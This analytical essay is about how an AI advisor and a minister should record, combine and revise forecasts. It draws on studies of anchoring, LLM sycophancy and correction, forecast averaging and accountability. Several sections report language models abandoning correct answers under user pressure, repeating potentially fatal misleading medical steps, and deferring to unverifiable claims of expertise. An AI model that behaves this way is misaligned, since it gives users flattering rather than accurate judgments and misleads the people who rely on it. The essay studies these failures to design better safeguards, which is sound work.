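Some increase is natural, since findings above the threshold are probably a little easier to see. But the increase was 28 points in the immediate group and 15 in the provisional group. A statistical model that used all the findings estimated the increases at 24 and 11 points, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

The extra agreement came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the immediate group marked it as present 76% of the time and the provisional group 65%. For critical findings that the AI flagged, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. A minister might likewise be less easily anchored on a very important question, though the team compared critical and non-critical findings only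 after seeing the main results.

### Good advice and bad advice

Recording their own reading first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The figures below cover the findings experts disagree about least, so the correct answers for these findings are the most reliable.

| | AI shown immediately | Provisional reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
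| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |

These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people, but they illustrate the trade-off. Taken at face value, a provisional reading loses two correct answers in every 100 when the AI is right and gains four when it is wrong, so it would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, which helps to explain why the immediate group was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%. Nobody can be right that often on most political questions, so a minister probably has more to gain from forming a view first.

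The provisional group was also stubborn. Its members changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings after they saw the AI's output. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they changed about 5% of their readings, although it was more accurate than they were. They found it useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the immediate group. They were also less inclined to consult a colleague when they had marked something that the AI hadn't flagged (6% of such findings, against 11%), even though disagreeing with a more accurate system should have worried them more.

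Campagner (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found both self-anchoring, in which people stick to their own first judgment, and automation bias, in which they follow a machine too readily. Recording a first reading doesn't fully protect against bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which investigators secretly changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Some radiologists gave up a correct first reading for the AI's wrong one, though this happened less often when the AI explained its recommendations.

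The doctors in the diagnostic trial were much more willing to revise. After doctors in the AI-second group read the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and the number of perfect scores on that part rose from 61 to 88. Fourteen of these doctors only pasted in what the study required and never discussed a case with the AI, but all 14 still changed something in their answers.

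The tasks were too different to compare directly, but how the advice was presented may have mattered. The radiologists saw a flag and a percentage, while the doctors saw reasons, criticism of their own diagnoses, and an instruction to keep or revise each answer. People can evidently still change a view they have committed to, but a number alone may not be enough to make them reconsider.

### The case for sealing both views

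The trial compared two orders, doctor first and AI first. In each, only the side that went first gave independent first answers. Recording both views before either side saw the other's would keep both independent, but no group in the trial did this, even though the abstract describes independent assessments by the clinician and the AI, and some press coverage said parallel analysis did best.

The case for sealing therefore rests on combining two results. The AI's list changed when it could see the doctor's answers, and the radiologists' readings changed when they could see the AI's. Keeping both views hidden at the start should prevent both effects. It should also make comparing them later more informative, because agreement between two independent answers supports them, and disagreement shows what needs a second look.

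Sealing is most useful when the advisor and the minister are similarly accurate. If the advisor is far more accurate than the minister, as the image classifier was more accurate than the radiologists, a minister who anchors on its estimate may end up with a better number. But the file would then contain largely the same opinion twice, and colleagues might mistake it for two independent opinions.

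Recording the AI's answer first requires only small practical changes. *Diagnostic Teammate*, a web demonstration that cites the trial, uses one request to get the AI's own answer to the case and another to compare it with the doctor's. Some doctors in the AI-second group got the AI's own answer by accident when they strayed from their instructions and pasted in only the case.

The stored answer should probably combine several attempts. In the trial, the AI sometimes gave different diagnoses to different doctors who had entered the same case. A minister's office could ask the neutral question in ten new conversations and record the median and range. The ten answers would share the model's biases, but they would show whether the 30% was stable or one of several numbers the advisor might have given.

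Answering before consulting the AI also adds only a modest amount of time, and a minister needs just a few seconds to write down an estimate such as "70%". AI-second doctors, who wrote their own answers before consulting the AI, took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for AI-first doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who strayed from the instructions, the gap grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

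The harder problem comes when the minister opens the advisor's estimate. A minister who has already written 70% might glance at the 30% and move on, as the radiologists usually did. The diagnostic trial suggests handling this better by showing the reasons on both sides, marking where they differ, and asking the minister to explicitly keep or revise the number. Whoever writes that comparison has seen both views, so the comparison can't count as a third independent opinion. The two original answers should stay unchanged in the file beside it.

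## Tests of whether firm models still accept correction

An advisor that keeps its 30% estimate when the minister objects may have good grounds, or it may never revise its estimates. The minister can't tell which until an objection turns out to be right. Bui's 25 flawed reports were too few to establish whether firm models still accept correction, but two larger studies from 2026 tested models on both good and bad objections.

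Such tests need two measures:

- **Resilience** is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when someone argues for a wrong one.
- **Openness to correction** is the share of initially wrong answers that a model puts right when someone argues for the correct one. Lopez and colleagues call this "corrigibility".

A model could score 100% on resilience by ignoring everybody, or 100% on openness by adopting whatever it heard last. To score well on both, it has to respond to the quality of the argument.

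### Helpful and misleading notes

Lopez and colleagues used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult real cases published with the experts' discussion and the final diagnosis. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model could reason before it answered. Each configuration went through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

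1. The model saw only the case.
2. The model also saw an expert's notes, which listed several possible diagnoses, including the right one, and recommended next steps.
3. The model saw misleading notes, with the right diagnosis missing from the list and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently of any notes, but expert notes still raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its high reasoning setting.

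The measured gain from good advice was four times the loss from bad advice, but this ratio is too generous to good advice because the right diagnosis was on the expert's list, and a model could include it just by copying. The models certainly did some copying, since the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once they had seen the notes. All 21 configurations also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which probably takes more than copying, but Lopez and colleagues could not work out how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

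The misleading notes were also fairly mild, because they left out the right answer but didn't argue for a wrong one. Even an omission can sharply reduce accuracy in a particular case. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o notes that doctors in the Everett trial had written when they missed the diagnosis. In three of the five cases with such notes, GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time. In another, its success rate fell from 90% to 2%.

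Doctors had judged some of the misleading next steps potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these in at least one of its 20 answers, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its high setting. Lopez and colleagues then kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's answers to a case. Across all configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. Asking an advisor the same question many times and filtering its answers this way can remove some of what it has copied, even after it has seen the user's view. The filter can't remove what the model copies in most of its answers, and GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after it was applied.

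### When the doctor argues

In a second experiment, the models that had read the expert's notes chose the single most likely diagnosis, and a simulated doctor then disagreed. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The doctor gave five supporting reasons in either case.

| Model | Openness to correction | Resilience | Arguing helps if the model was right in fewer than |
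|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50% of disagreements |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 81% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 64% |

GPT-4o accepted the doctor's argument in 100% of cases where the argument was right and 97% where it was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with reasoning kept far more of its correct answers than GPT-5 without reasoning, but it rejected about three-quarters of the valid corrections.

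The last column applies a rule from Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of its disagreements, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, and gives up a share *k* of its right ones. Arguing then changes its accuracy by:

(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when *a* is less than c/(c + k). For GPT-5 with reasoning, *c* is 0.263 and *k* is 0.062, so the threshold is 0.263/0.325, or 81%.

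Lopez and colleagues describe the GPT-5 versions that reason as broadly "dogmatic", but GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a right argument as to accept a wrong one. Without reasoning, it was less than twice as likely. The reasoning version changes its answer much less often, but when it does, the change is better evidence that the doctor's argument was right.

Which version is better depends on how often the model is right when the two sides disagree. If it is right half the time, GPT-5 ends up with about 70 correct answers per 100 disagreements without reasoning and 60 with it. If it is right 80% of the time, GPT-5 ends up with 61 without reasoning and 80 with it. The two versions do equally well when the model is right about 60% of the time. Nobody has measured how often the model is right in disagreements over political forecasts, so a minister's office would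 have to estimate this from its own records.

Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because Lopez and colleagues used a separate chat release of GPT-5 for the setting without reasoning. The versions that did reason all had an openness between 26.3% and 27.5%, so more time to reason made almost no difference.

The measure of openness also came from unusual mistakes, in which the models had read an expert's list containing the right diagnosis and still chosen something else. A strong model would make fewer such mistakes, and those that remained may have been the hardest cases. Such a model might accept correction more readily on an ordinary error, such as overlooking a fact.

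Most models responded to the quality of the argument. In 20 of the 21 configurations, a plausible wrong diagnosis persuaded the model more often than an implausible one. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. The non-reasoning configuration of GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the doctor gave reasons and 16.5% when the doctor only asserted a different diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have examined the reasons critically when the doctor gave them, but treated a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment.

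For models that conform easily, they recommend getting the AI's view before the doctor shares any reasoning, which is the first half of the commit-first procedure. They suggest treating more dogmatic models as a separate second opinion, without much follow-on discussion. This advice is sensible, but the first answer has to be recorded where later discussion can't change it. GPT-4o had already chosen a diagnosis before the doctor argued with it, and that did almost nothing to stop it from changing its answer.

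### The same trade-off in newer models

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2026. They gave the models exam questions with an added sentence that supported a particular answer. The sentence was attributed either to the user or to a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions it corrected a wrong answer the model had given, and in the other half it contradicted a right one.

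| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were correct, so an average acceptance rate of 27% means that Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the correct ones from reliable sources. It looks much better if we consider only its resistance to the user. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem, because its average of 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

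Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they had the same side effect of making models less willing to follow reliable sources. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 across the conditions tested on the four newest models. Telling an AI advisor to stand up to the minister could therefore make it less willing to accept a correction from an embassy.

To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and these models have billions of them. The researchers:

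1. collected 512 replies in which the model had given in to a user,
2. estimated how much less likely those replies would become if each weight were zero,
3. protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and
4. set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

Llama then gave in to users less often. When a user pushed back after it had answered, it gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%. Its scores on general tests barely changed, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size barely changed them either.

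The altered models also responded less to reliable sources, although no such source had appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. When a reliable source gave the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the shift towards that answer, measured in log-odds, fell by 53%. The shift towards wrong answers from reliable sources fell by 40%, so the operation did more harm than good on this measure. The result was somewhat better in Qwen, where the shift towards right answers fell by 25% and the shift towards wrong ones by 36%.

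When the researchers chose the weights again using only examples of reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, and selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours evidently depend on some of the same weights, but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without reducing the other.

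Training a model to hold firm can also make it worse at accepting correction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after reading a reference note by 53.7 points. Training models to keep right answers and correct wrong ones at the same time worked better, but it still failed to improve both skills in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

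An advisor chosen for its overall score may still reject many valid corrections. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compares three training methods on 800 medical questions, using a score that combines keeping right answers under pressure and correcting wrong ones when given valid evidence. The method with the best overall score, 90%, corrected only 60% of the wrong answers, while the one that corrected 98% scored 36% overall.

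### Room to reconsider

Some models avoid much of this trade-off. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested three models by replying "You are wrong!" after each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 right answers, GPT-5.2 gave up 30 and Gemini 3 Pro gave up 14, but each corrected 11 wrong ones. Gemini, the firmest of the three, started with the fewest wrong answers, so it also corrected the largest share of its mistakes.

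Reply length may explain part of the trade-off in other studies. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited how much the models could write before giving a final answer.

| Qwen3-4B on general knowledge questions | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers put right | 12.3% | 43.2% |
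| Right answers given up | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model corrected over three times as many of its mistakes and changed only a few more right answers to wrong ones. On a set of science questions, its losses stayed at 3.6% while its corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6%. The user supplied no information in either case, so the gain came from the model checking its own work.

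Lee also looked inside the models for a signal shared by good and bad switches. A simple classifier trained to recognise when a model would correct a wrong answer could also help predict when it would abandon a right one, but only if the replies were short. This suggests that a model with no room to reason has a general readiness to switch, and that reasoning separates the good switches from the bad ones.

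Shapira's prompts asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so those results may overstate how closely the two behaviours are linked. But short replies can't fully explain the link, because the models in Lopez's experiment wrote step-by-step explanations and still split into those that gave in easily and those that resisted changing their answers. It is therefore better to let a minister's advisor work through an objection in writing before it gives a new number.

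### Pleasing the user or trusting the claim

If sycophancy is an attempt to please, as the word suggests, a model should defer most to the user, whose approval matters, and less when the user isn't watching. Shapira and colleagues tested both predictions on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The source experiment used questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. Only the origin of the claim changed. The models followed claims from users somewhat more often than claims from a friend of the user, but they followed claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than claims from users. They also gave more weight to a source described as having a better record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

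Most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it. If the same holds for forecasts, the advisor will shift its estimate much more when the minister says "the intelligence service puts it at 70%" than when the minister says "I think it's 70%", even though it has only the minister's word in both cases.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that models take claims about reliability on trust too. They showed Claude Sonnet 5 a doctor's answer along with the case, and varied the doctor's supposed record on nine earlier cases:

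| Doctor's claimed record | Wrong answers put right | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 9 | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| None given | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| 9 out of 9 | 69.5% | 11.1% |

Giving more weight to a doctor with a better record makes sense, but Sonnet had no way to check the record. It also judged some answers by the rank of the person giving them. Its accuracy rose by 8.8 points when a specialist gave the right answer but fell by 4.2 points when a medical student gave the same answer, even though a correct suggestion shouldn't make anyone less accurate.

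In the audience experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both versions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer, and gave them a separate task in which the best choice sometimes depended on the audience.

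If models defer just as much when the user can't see the answer, they seem to be treating the user's claim as information and giving it too much weight. Much of their deference is then probably not an attempt to win approval in the moment. Results from Ma and colleagues also support this. Their four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading a reference note, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. If the models had deferred mainly to win approval, they would have corrected more answers when the note was presented as the user's opinion.

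Training for approval could still have left models with a habit of deferring, no matter who reads their answers. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved training stages of 30 open models to find where this behaviour begins. They wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, then had a user disagree. In most cases, the model already gave way before the final training that turns it into an assistant, and that training sometimes increased the tendency and sometimes reduced it. In OLMo 3 7B, the tendency rose sharply when the developers added examples of instructions to the earlier training data. Some deference may therefore come from learning how helpful conversations go, before anyone has rated the model's replies.

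### What exposure can and can't fix

The audience result matters for the commit-first procedure because part of the procedure's appeal is that others can see when an estimate changes. A human official who wanted to please the minister might hesitate to move an estimate from 30% to 70% if colleagues would read about the change. But a model that has simply given the minister's opinion too much weight isn't hiding anything, so telling it that auditors will read the file probably won't make it weigh the opinion any better.

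The file is still useful to its readers. Recording the advisor's estimate before it sees the minister's view works whether the advisor would have deferred to please the minister or because it trusted the claim.

After the reveal, telling the advisor how much weight the minister's opinion deserves should help more. Lopez and colleagues tried something similar, adding a statement that the doctor wasn't confident and might have made mistakes. In all three models tested, this restored the correct diagnoses lost to misleading notes while keeping the gains from expert ones. The statement also included an instruction to analyse the case independently, so the admission of doubt may not explain the whole effect. A minister could say "I've seen the same briefing as you and have nothing to add", which would tell the advisor that, by Bayes' rule, it should change its estimate little or not at all.

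It is less clear whether answering first makes the advisor weigh the minister's view more accurately. Shapira and colleagues compared claims made with the question to claims made after the model had answered. For the same question and the same wrong suggestion, adoption in the two orders had a correlation of 0.49, so a model's behaviour in one order accounts for only about a quarter (0.49² = 0.24) of the variation in the other. An office that tests an advisor by stating the minister's view at the start therefore can't assume that the results will hold when the view is revealed later. The correlation doesn't show which order leads to more capitulation, and the two orders also differed in wording, since only the later claims began with "Are you sure?"

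Neither Lopez's team nor Shapira's randomly assigned models to work with or without a commit-first procedure. In Lopez's second experiment, every model read the expert's notes and then chose a diagnosis before the doctor argued. A direct test would give the same objections, some right and some wrong, to advisors with and without a recorded estimate, and would report resilience and openness separately. It would need nearly 400 initially wrong answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in openness from 60% to 50%.

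## Forecasts revised after seeing a human estimate, compared with simple averaging

Most of the tests so far used questions with known answers, but a minister needs forecasts. An early forecasting study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), used almost the same order as the commit-first procedure. It asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a probability, showed them the median forecast of a human crowd, and asked for a new probability. Both models are long out of date, but the study raises the still-relevant question of whether the advisor should revise its estimate at all, or whether a fixed formula should combine it with the human one.

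### The silicon-crowd experiment

The study used 31 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year, from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Nobody knew the answers at the time, so they can't have been in the models' training data. Each model went through every question three times, which gave 93 pairs of first and revised forecasts per model. Each forecast was a range, and the researchers used its midpoint.

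After the model made its first forecast, the researchers gave it the median human forecast. They told it that a single forecaster rarely beats a crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to explain how it had balanced the two risks. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | First forecast | Revised forecast | Average of first forecast and human median |
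|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Seeing the human median made both models more accurate, but simply averaging the model and human forecasts did slightly better than the models' revisions. The difference was statistically significant for both models. However, the test overstates the evidence because it treated three attempts at the same question as independent, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the comparison.

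The models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the crowd's figure, with a correlation of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't show what fraction of the gap the models closed, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd's figure would have a correlation of 1, as would one that always moved the whole way. The models may therefore have done worse than simple averaging by moving too little, too much, or too little in some cases and too much in others.

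The human figure was also better than most ministers could supply. It was the median from a tournament with 925 forecasters, collected after they had seen the community's prediction and had time to update. The study had no control like RAND's, in which the models simply tried again, so part of the improvement may have come from the second attempt.

### Newer models and market prices

Later studies often use the price on a prediction market as the human view. Traders on these markets buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 70 cents, the price implies a probability of about 70%.

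In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) measured what a model loses by seeing an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They asked four open models without web access 4,974 questions, once with the outside forecast in the prompt and once without it.

| | Outside forecast hidden | Outside forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
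| Correlation with the outside forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average gap from the outside forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Most that combining the two could improve the outside forecast's score | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Seeing the outside forecast made the models more accurate but more than halved what their forecasts could add to it. Da and Huang found a similar trade-off among people on Estimize. The models answered in separate prompts, so the model experiment doesn't show whether recording an estimate first would reduce that loss.

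Three other studies allow a comparison between a model's own revision and a fixed rule:

- Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, asked GPT-5.1 whether companies would use certain words in their next earnings call. The model read news and the previous call's transcript, and had instructions to treat the market price as a starting point and update it. The rule mixed 70% of the price with 30% of the revised forecast.
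- Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price in a trading simulation, using questions from September 2026. Gemini kept about half of its disagreement with the market. The rules mixed the price with the average forecast of four models that hadn't seen it.
- Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news. The rule used weights fitted to the outcomes of other questions.

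| Test | Market alone | Model after seeing the price | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1402 | 0.1470 | 0.1392 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.199 | About 0.209 | 0.205 (half market), 0.200 (80% market) |
| Bridgewater's system | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

The rule did better than revision for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, though the margins were small and Gemini's rule also used three other models. In that study, nothing beat the market alone. The wording used to reveal the price affected GPT-5.1's score more than the rule did. When the prompt included the price without instructions for using it, the score was 0.1674, much worse than the 0.1470 in the table.

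Bridgewater's system probably did better by revising than it would have by simple averaging. The rule in that row doesn't test keeping the forecast and the price apart, because it mixed the price with a forecast that had already taken the price into account. But we can estimate how a simple average would have done, using the identity that explained the Estimize results. The system scored 0.085 without the price, and the price scored 0.096. Averaging the two forecasts would score 0.0905 (the mean of those scores) minus a quarter of the average squared gap between them. To match the revised forecast's 0.075, the system's forecast and the price would typically have to differ by about 25 percentage points, which is a large gap.

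Another of Bridgewater's experiments may explain why. The researchers collected ten forecasts from the system for each question and combined them in several ways. A plain average scored 0.1140, and a model that read all ten and used its own judgment scored 0.1168. The best score, 0.1125, came from a model that searched for facts to settle the disagreements and kept the plain average unless it was highly confident in a change. Letting a model depart from the average seems to improve the forecast when the model can find new information, but to make it slightly worse when the model can only weigh the existing forecasts.

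### The case for never revising

On one view, the advisor should never revise its estimate in response to the minister's number. The office keeps both original numbers and combines them using a formula chosen in advance. The minister's 70% then gets the same weight whether the minister mentions it in passing or insists on it.

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick studied how people change a numerical estimate after seeing someone else's. People often chose one of the two estimates instead of averaging them, and most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Choosing works better than averaging when one person is much more accurate, the two rarely err in opposite directions, and people can tell who the better judge is. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Soll and Larrick found that many people think an average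 is no more accurate than the typical estimate in it, overlooking that errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Language models can also misjudge how far to revise. Kumaran and colleagues found that they can overreact to opposing advice. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) found that the small models they tested often revised their forecasts in the right direction after seeing news, but by much less than human forecasters did. An office would struggle to correct for an error that changes direction with the model and the kind of evidence.

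A formula can also use a weaker forecaster to improve on a stronger one. The best single model in the study by Tiwari and colleagues scored 0.0946, much worse than the outside forecast's 0.0757. Combining the outside forecast with all four models, using weights learned from past outcomes, still improved the score to 0.0732. The gain was nearly as large on 1,173 later questions, but it could have been due to chance.

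The main objection to combining the estimates by formula is that a formula treats a hunch the same as an estimate based on recent news. The office can get around this by giving the news, but not the minister's estimate, to a fresh copy of the advisor. That copy records a new estimate, which the formula then combines with the minister's.

### Two rules applied to 30% and 70%

The simplest rule gives both estimates equal weight:

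(30% + 70%)/2 = 50%

Whether the talks fail or succeed, a forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. One of the original estimates will score 0.09 and the other 0.49, an average of 0.29. Averaging the two estimates is therefore expected to score 0.04 better than picking one of them at random.

The other rule uses past accuracy. It needs three figures from earlier cases: the minister's average Brier score, the advisor's, and the average squared gap between their estimates. Rearranging a formula from Tiwari and colleagues gives the weight that would have worked best in those cases:

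advisor's weight = 1/2 + (minister's score − advisor's score)/(2 × average squared gap)

Suppose the minister has averaged 0.25 and the advisor 0.20, with an average squared gap of 0.10 (a typical difference of about 32 points). The advisor's weight is 1/2 + 0.05/0.20 = 0.75, and the minister gets the remaining 0.25. The combined estimate is:

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%

In the earlier cases, these weights would have scored about 0.194, compared with 0.20 for equal weights. That is a small gain, and a few dozen forecasts could easily produce the wrong weights. *TimeSeek* (2026) cites older research in which simple averages performed well when the right weights were uncertain. Learned weights can do better with enough data. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), weights learned from 160 questions beat simple averages of 15 models on 94 later questions.

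An office can start with equal weights and rely more on the record as it grows. Tiwari and colleagues handled small samples this way. After n resolved questions, they gave a source's own record a share of n/(n + 50) and the overall record the rest. If the office used the same share, the advisor's weight would move halfway from 0.5 to 0.75 after 50 forecasts, reaching 0.625. The combined estimate would then be 45%.

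### Where averaging fails

**One party knows much more.** By the formula above, an equal average does worse than the advisor alone once the difference between their scores exceeds half the average squared gap. If the difference equals the whole average squared gap, the minister's number should get no weight. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026), the mix with the best Brier score gave all the weight to an ensemble of flu models and none to the prediction market. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining the best human with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Gemini alone. The minister can also know more than the advisor, for example after a private talk with the other delegation, and weights based on past cases would not reflect that.

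If the AI advisor and the decision-maker both rely on the same misleading report, averaging their estimates can't remove the error they both took from it. The same is true of a Delphi panel.

Separate evidence causes the opposite problem. Suppose half of all such talks fail, and the advisor and the minister each hold an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of failure. Each estimates a 75% chance of failure, so the average is also 75%. But Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios, which gives odds of 9 to 1 (1 × 3 × 3), or 90%. An average can't exceed the highest estimate in it, so the office needs to know what evidence each estimate rests on before it applies a formula.

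**The user can exaggerate to shift the average.** A minister who has seen the advisor's estimate of 30% and wants an equal-weight average of 60% can report 90%. Sealing both estimates prevents the minister from targeting an exact result, but a minister who believes 70% can still report 100% and raise the average from 50% to 65%. Taking the median would limit the effect of one extreme number in a large group, but with only two numbers the median is the same as the average.

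Scoring the minister's own forecasts gives some protection against exaggeration. If the minister believes 70%, writing 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while writing 100% has a worse expected score of 0.30. Habitual exaggeration would also reduce the minister's future weight under the accuracy rule. Neither deterrent will do much if the minister cares more about winning this week's argument than about a score.

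### Why a recommendation can't be averaged

If the advisor recommends continuing the talks and the minister wants to suspend them, their views cannot be averaged. A compromise, such as sending a more junior delegation, might be worse than either option.

Treating recommendations as votes doesn't solve this, because it discards information. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of rules for combining human and AI decisions, turned forecasts above 50% into "will happen" and those below into "won't happen", and assigned forecasts of exactly 50% at random. Under this rule, forecasts of 30% and 70% become one vote each way, and their average, 50%, is assigned at random. Forecasts of 45% and 95% would also split the vote, even though their average is 70%.

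A recommendation depends on a probability and an estimate of what each outcome would cost. The office can combine the probabilities first and then consider the costs. Suppose a fallback plan costs £9 million to prepare and would save £20 million if the talks failed. It is worth preparing if the chance of failure is above 9/20, or 45%. The minister should therefore prepare the plan if the forecasts are weighted equally, which gives 50%, but not if they are weighted 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 40%.

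In political decisions the downsides are rarely so clear, and a good forecasting record doesn't qualify the advisor to decide how much they count. If the two sides accept the same probability and still recommend different things, they disagree about the downsides or about what matters. The file should then include both recommendations, and the minister should choose.

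## Requiring written reasons for a change of mind

If the advisor moves from 30% to 46%, readers of the file will want to know why, so the last step of the commit-first procedure requires written reasons. This is meant to discourage changes the advisor can't defend, but the advisor may make them anyway and then write a plausible explanation.

The expectation of having to justify one's views, which psychologists call accountability, has mixed effects on people. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis cites studies in which accountability brought people's probability estimates closer to how often the events happened. In other studies, it made people more defensive or more easily distracted by weak evidence.

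### Three ways people respond

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) set out to explain when each of these effects occurs. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues of the time, such as capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people knew their answers were confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters described this person as liberal or as conservative, or gave no hint of their views.

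The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Some people wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their opinions on a scale, while others marked their opinions first. Two raters then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone who also worried about victims, or about executing an innocent person, scored higher.

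| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinion marked first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. People who knew their audience's views and wrote their thoughts first conformed to those views. Compared with people who had no audience, they gave opinions that were 0.69 points more liberal when the audience was liberal and 0.43 points more conservative when the audience was conservative.

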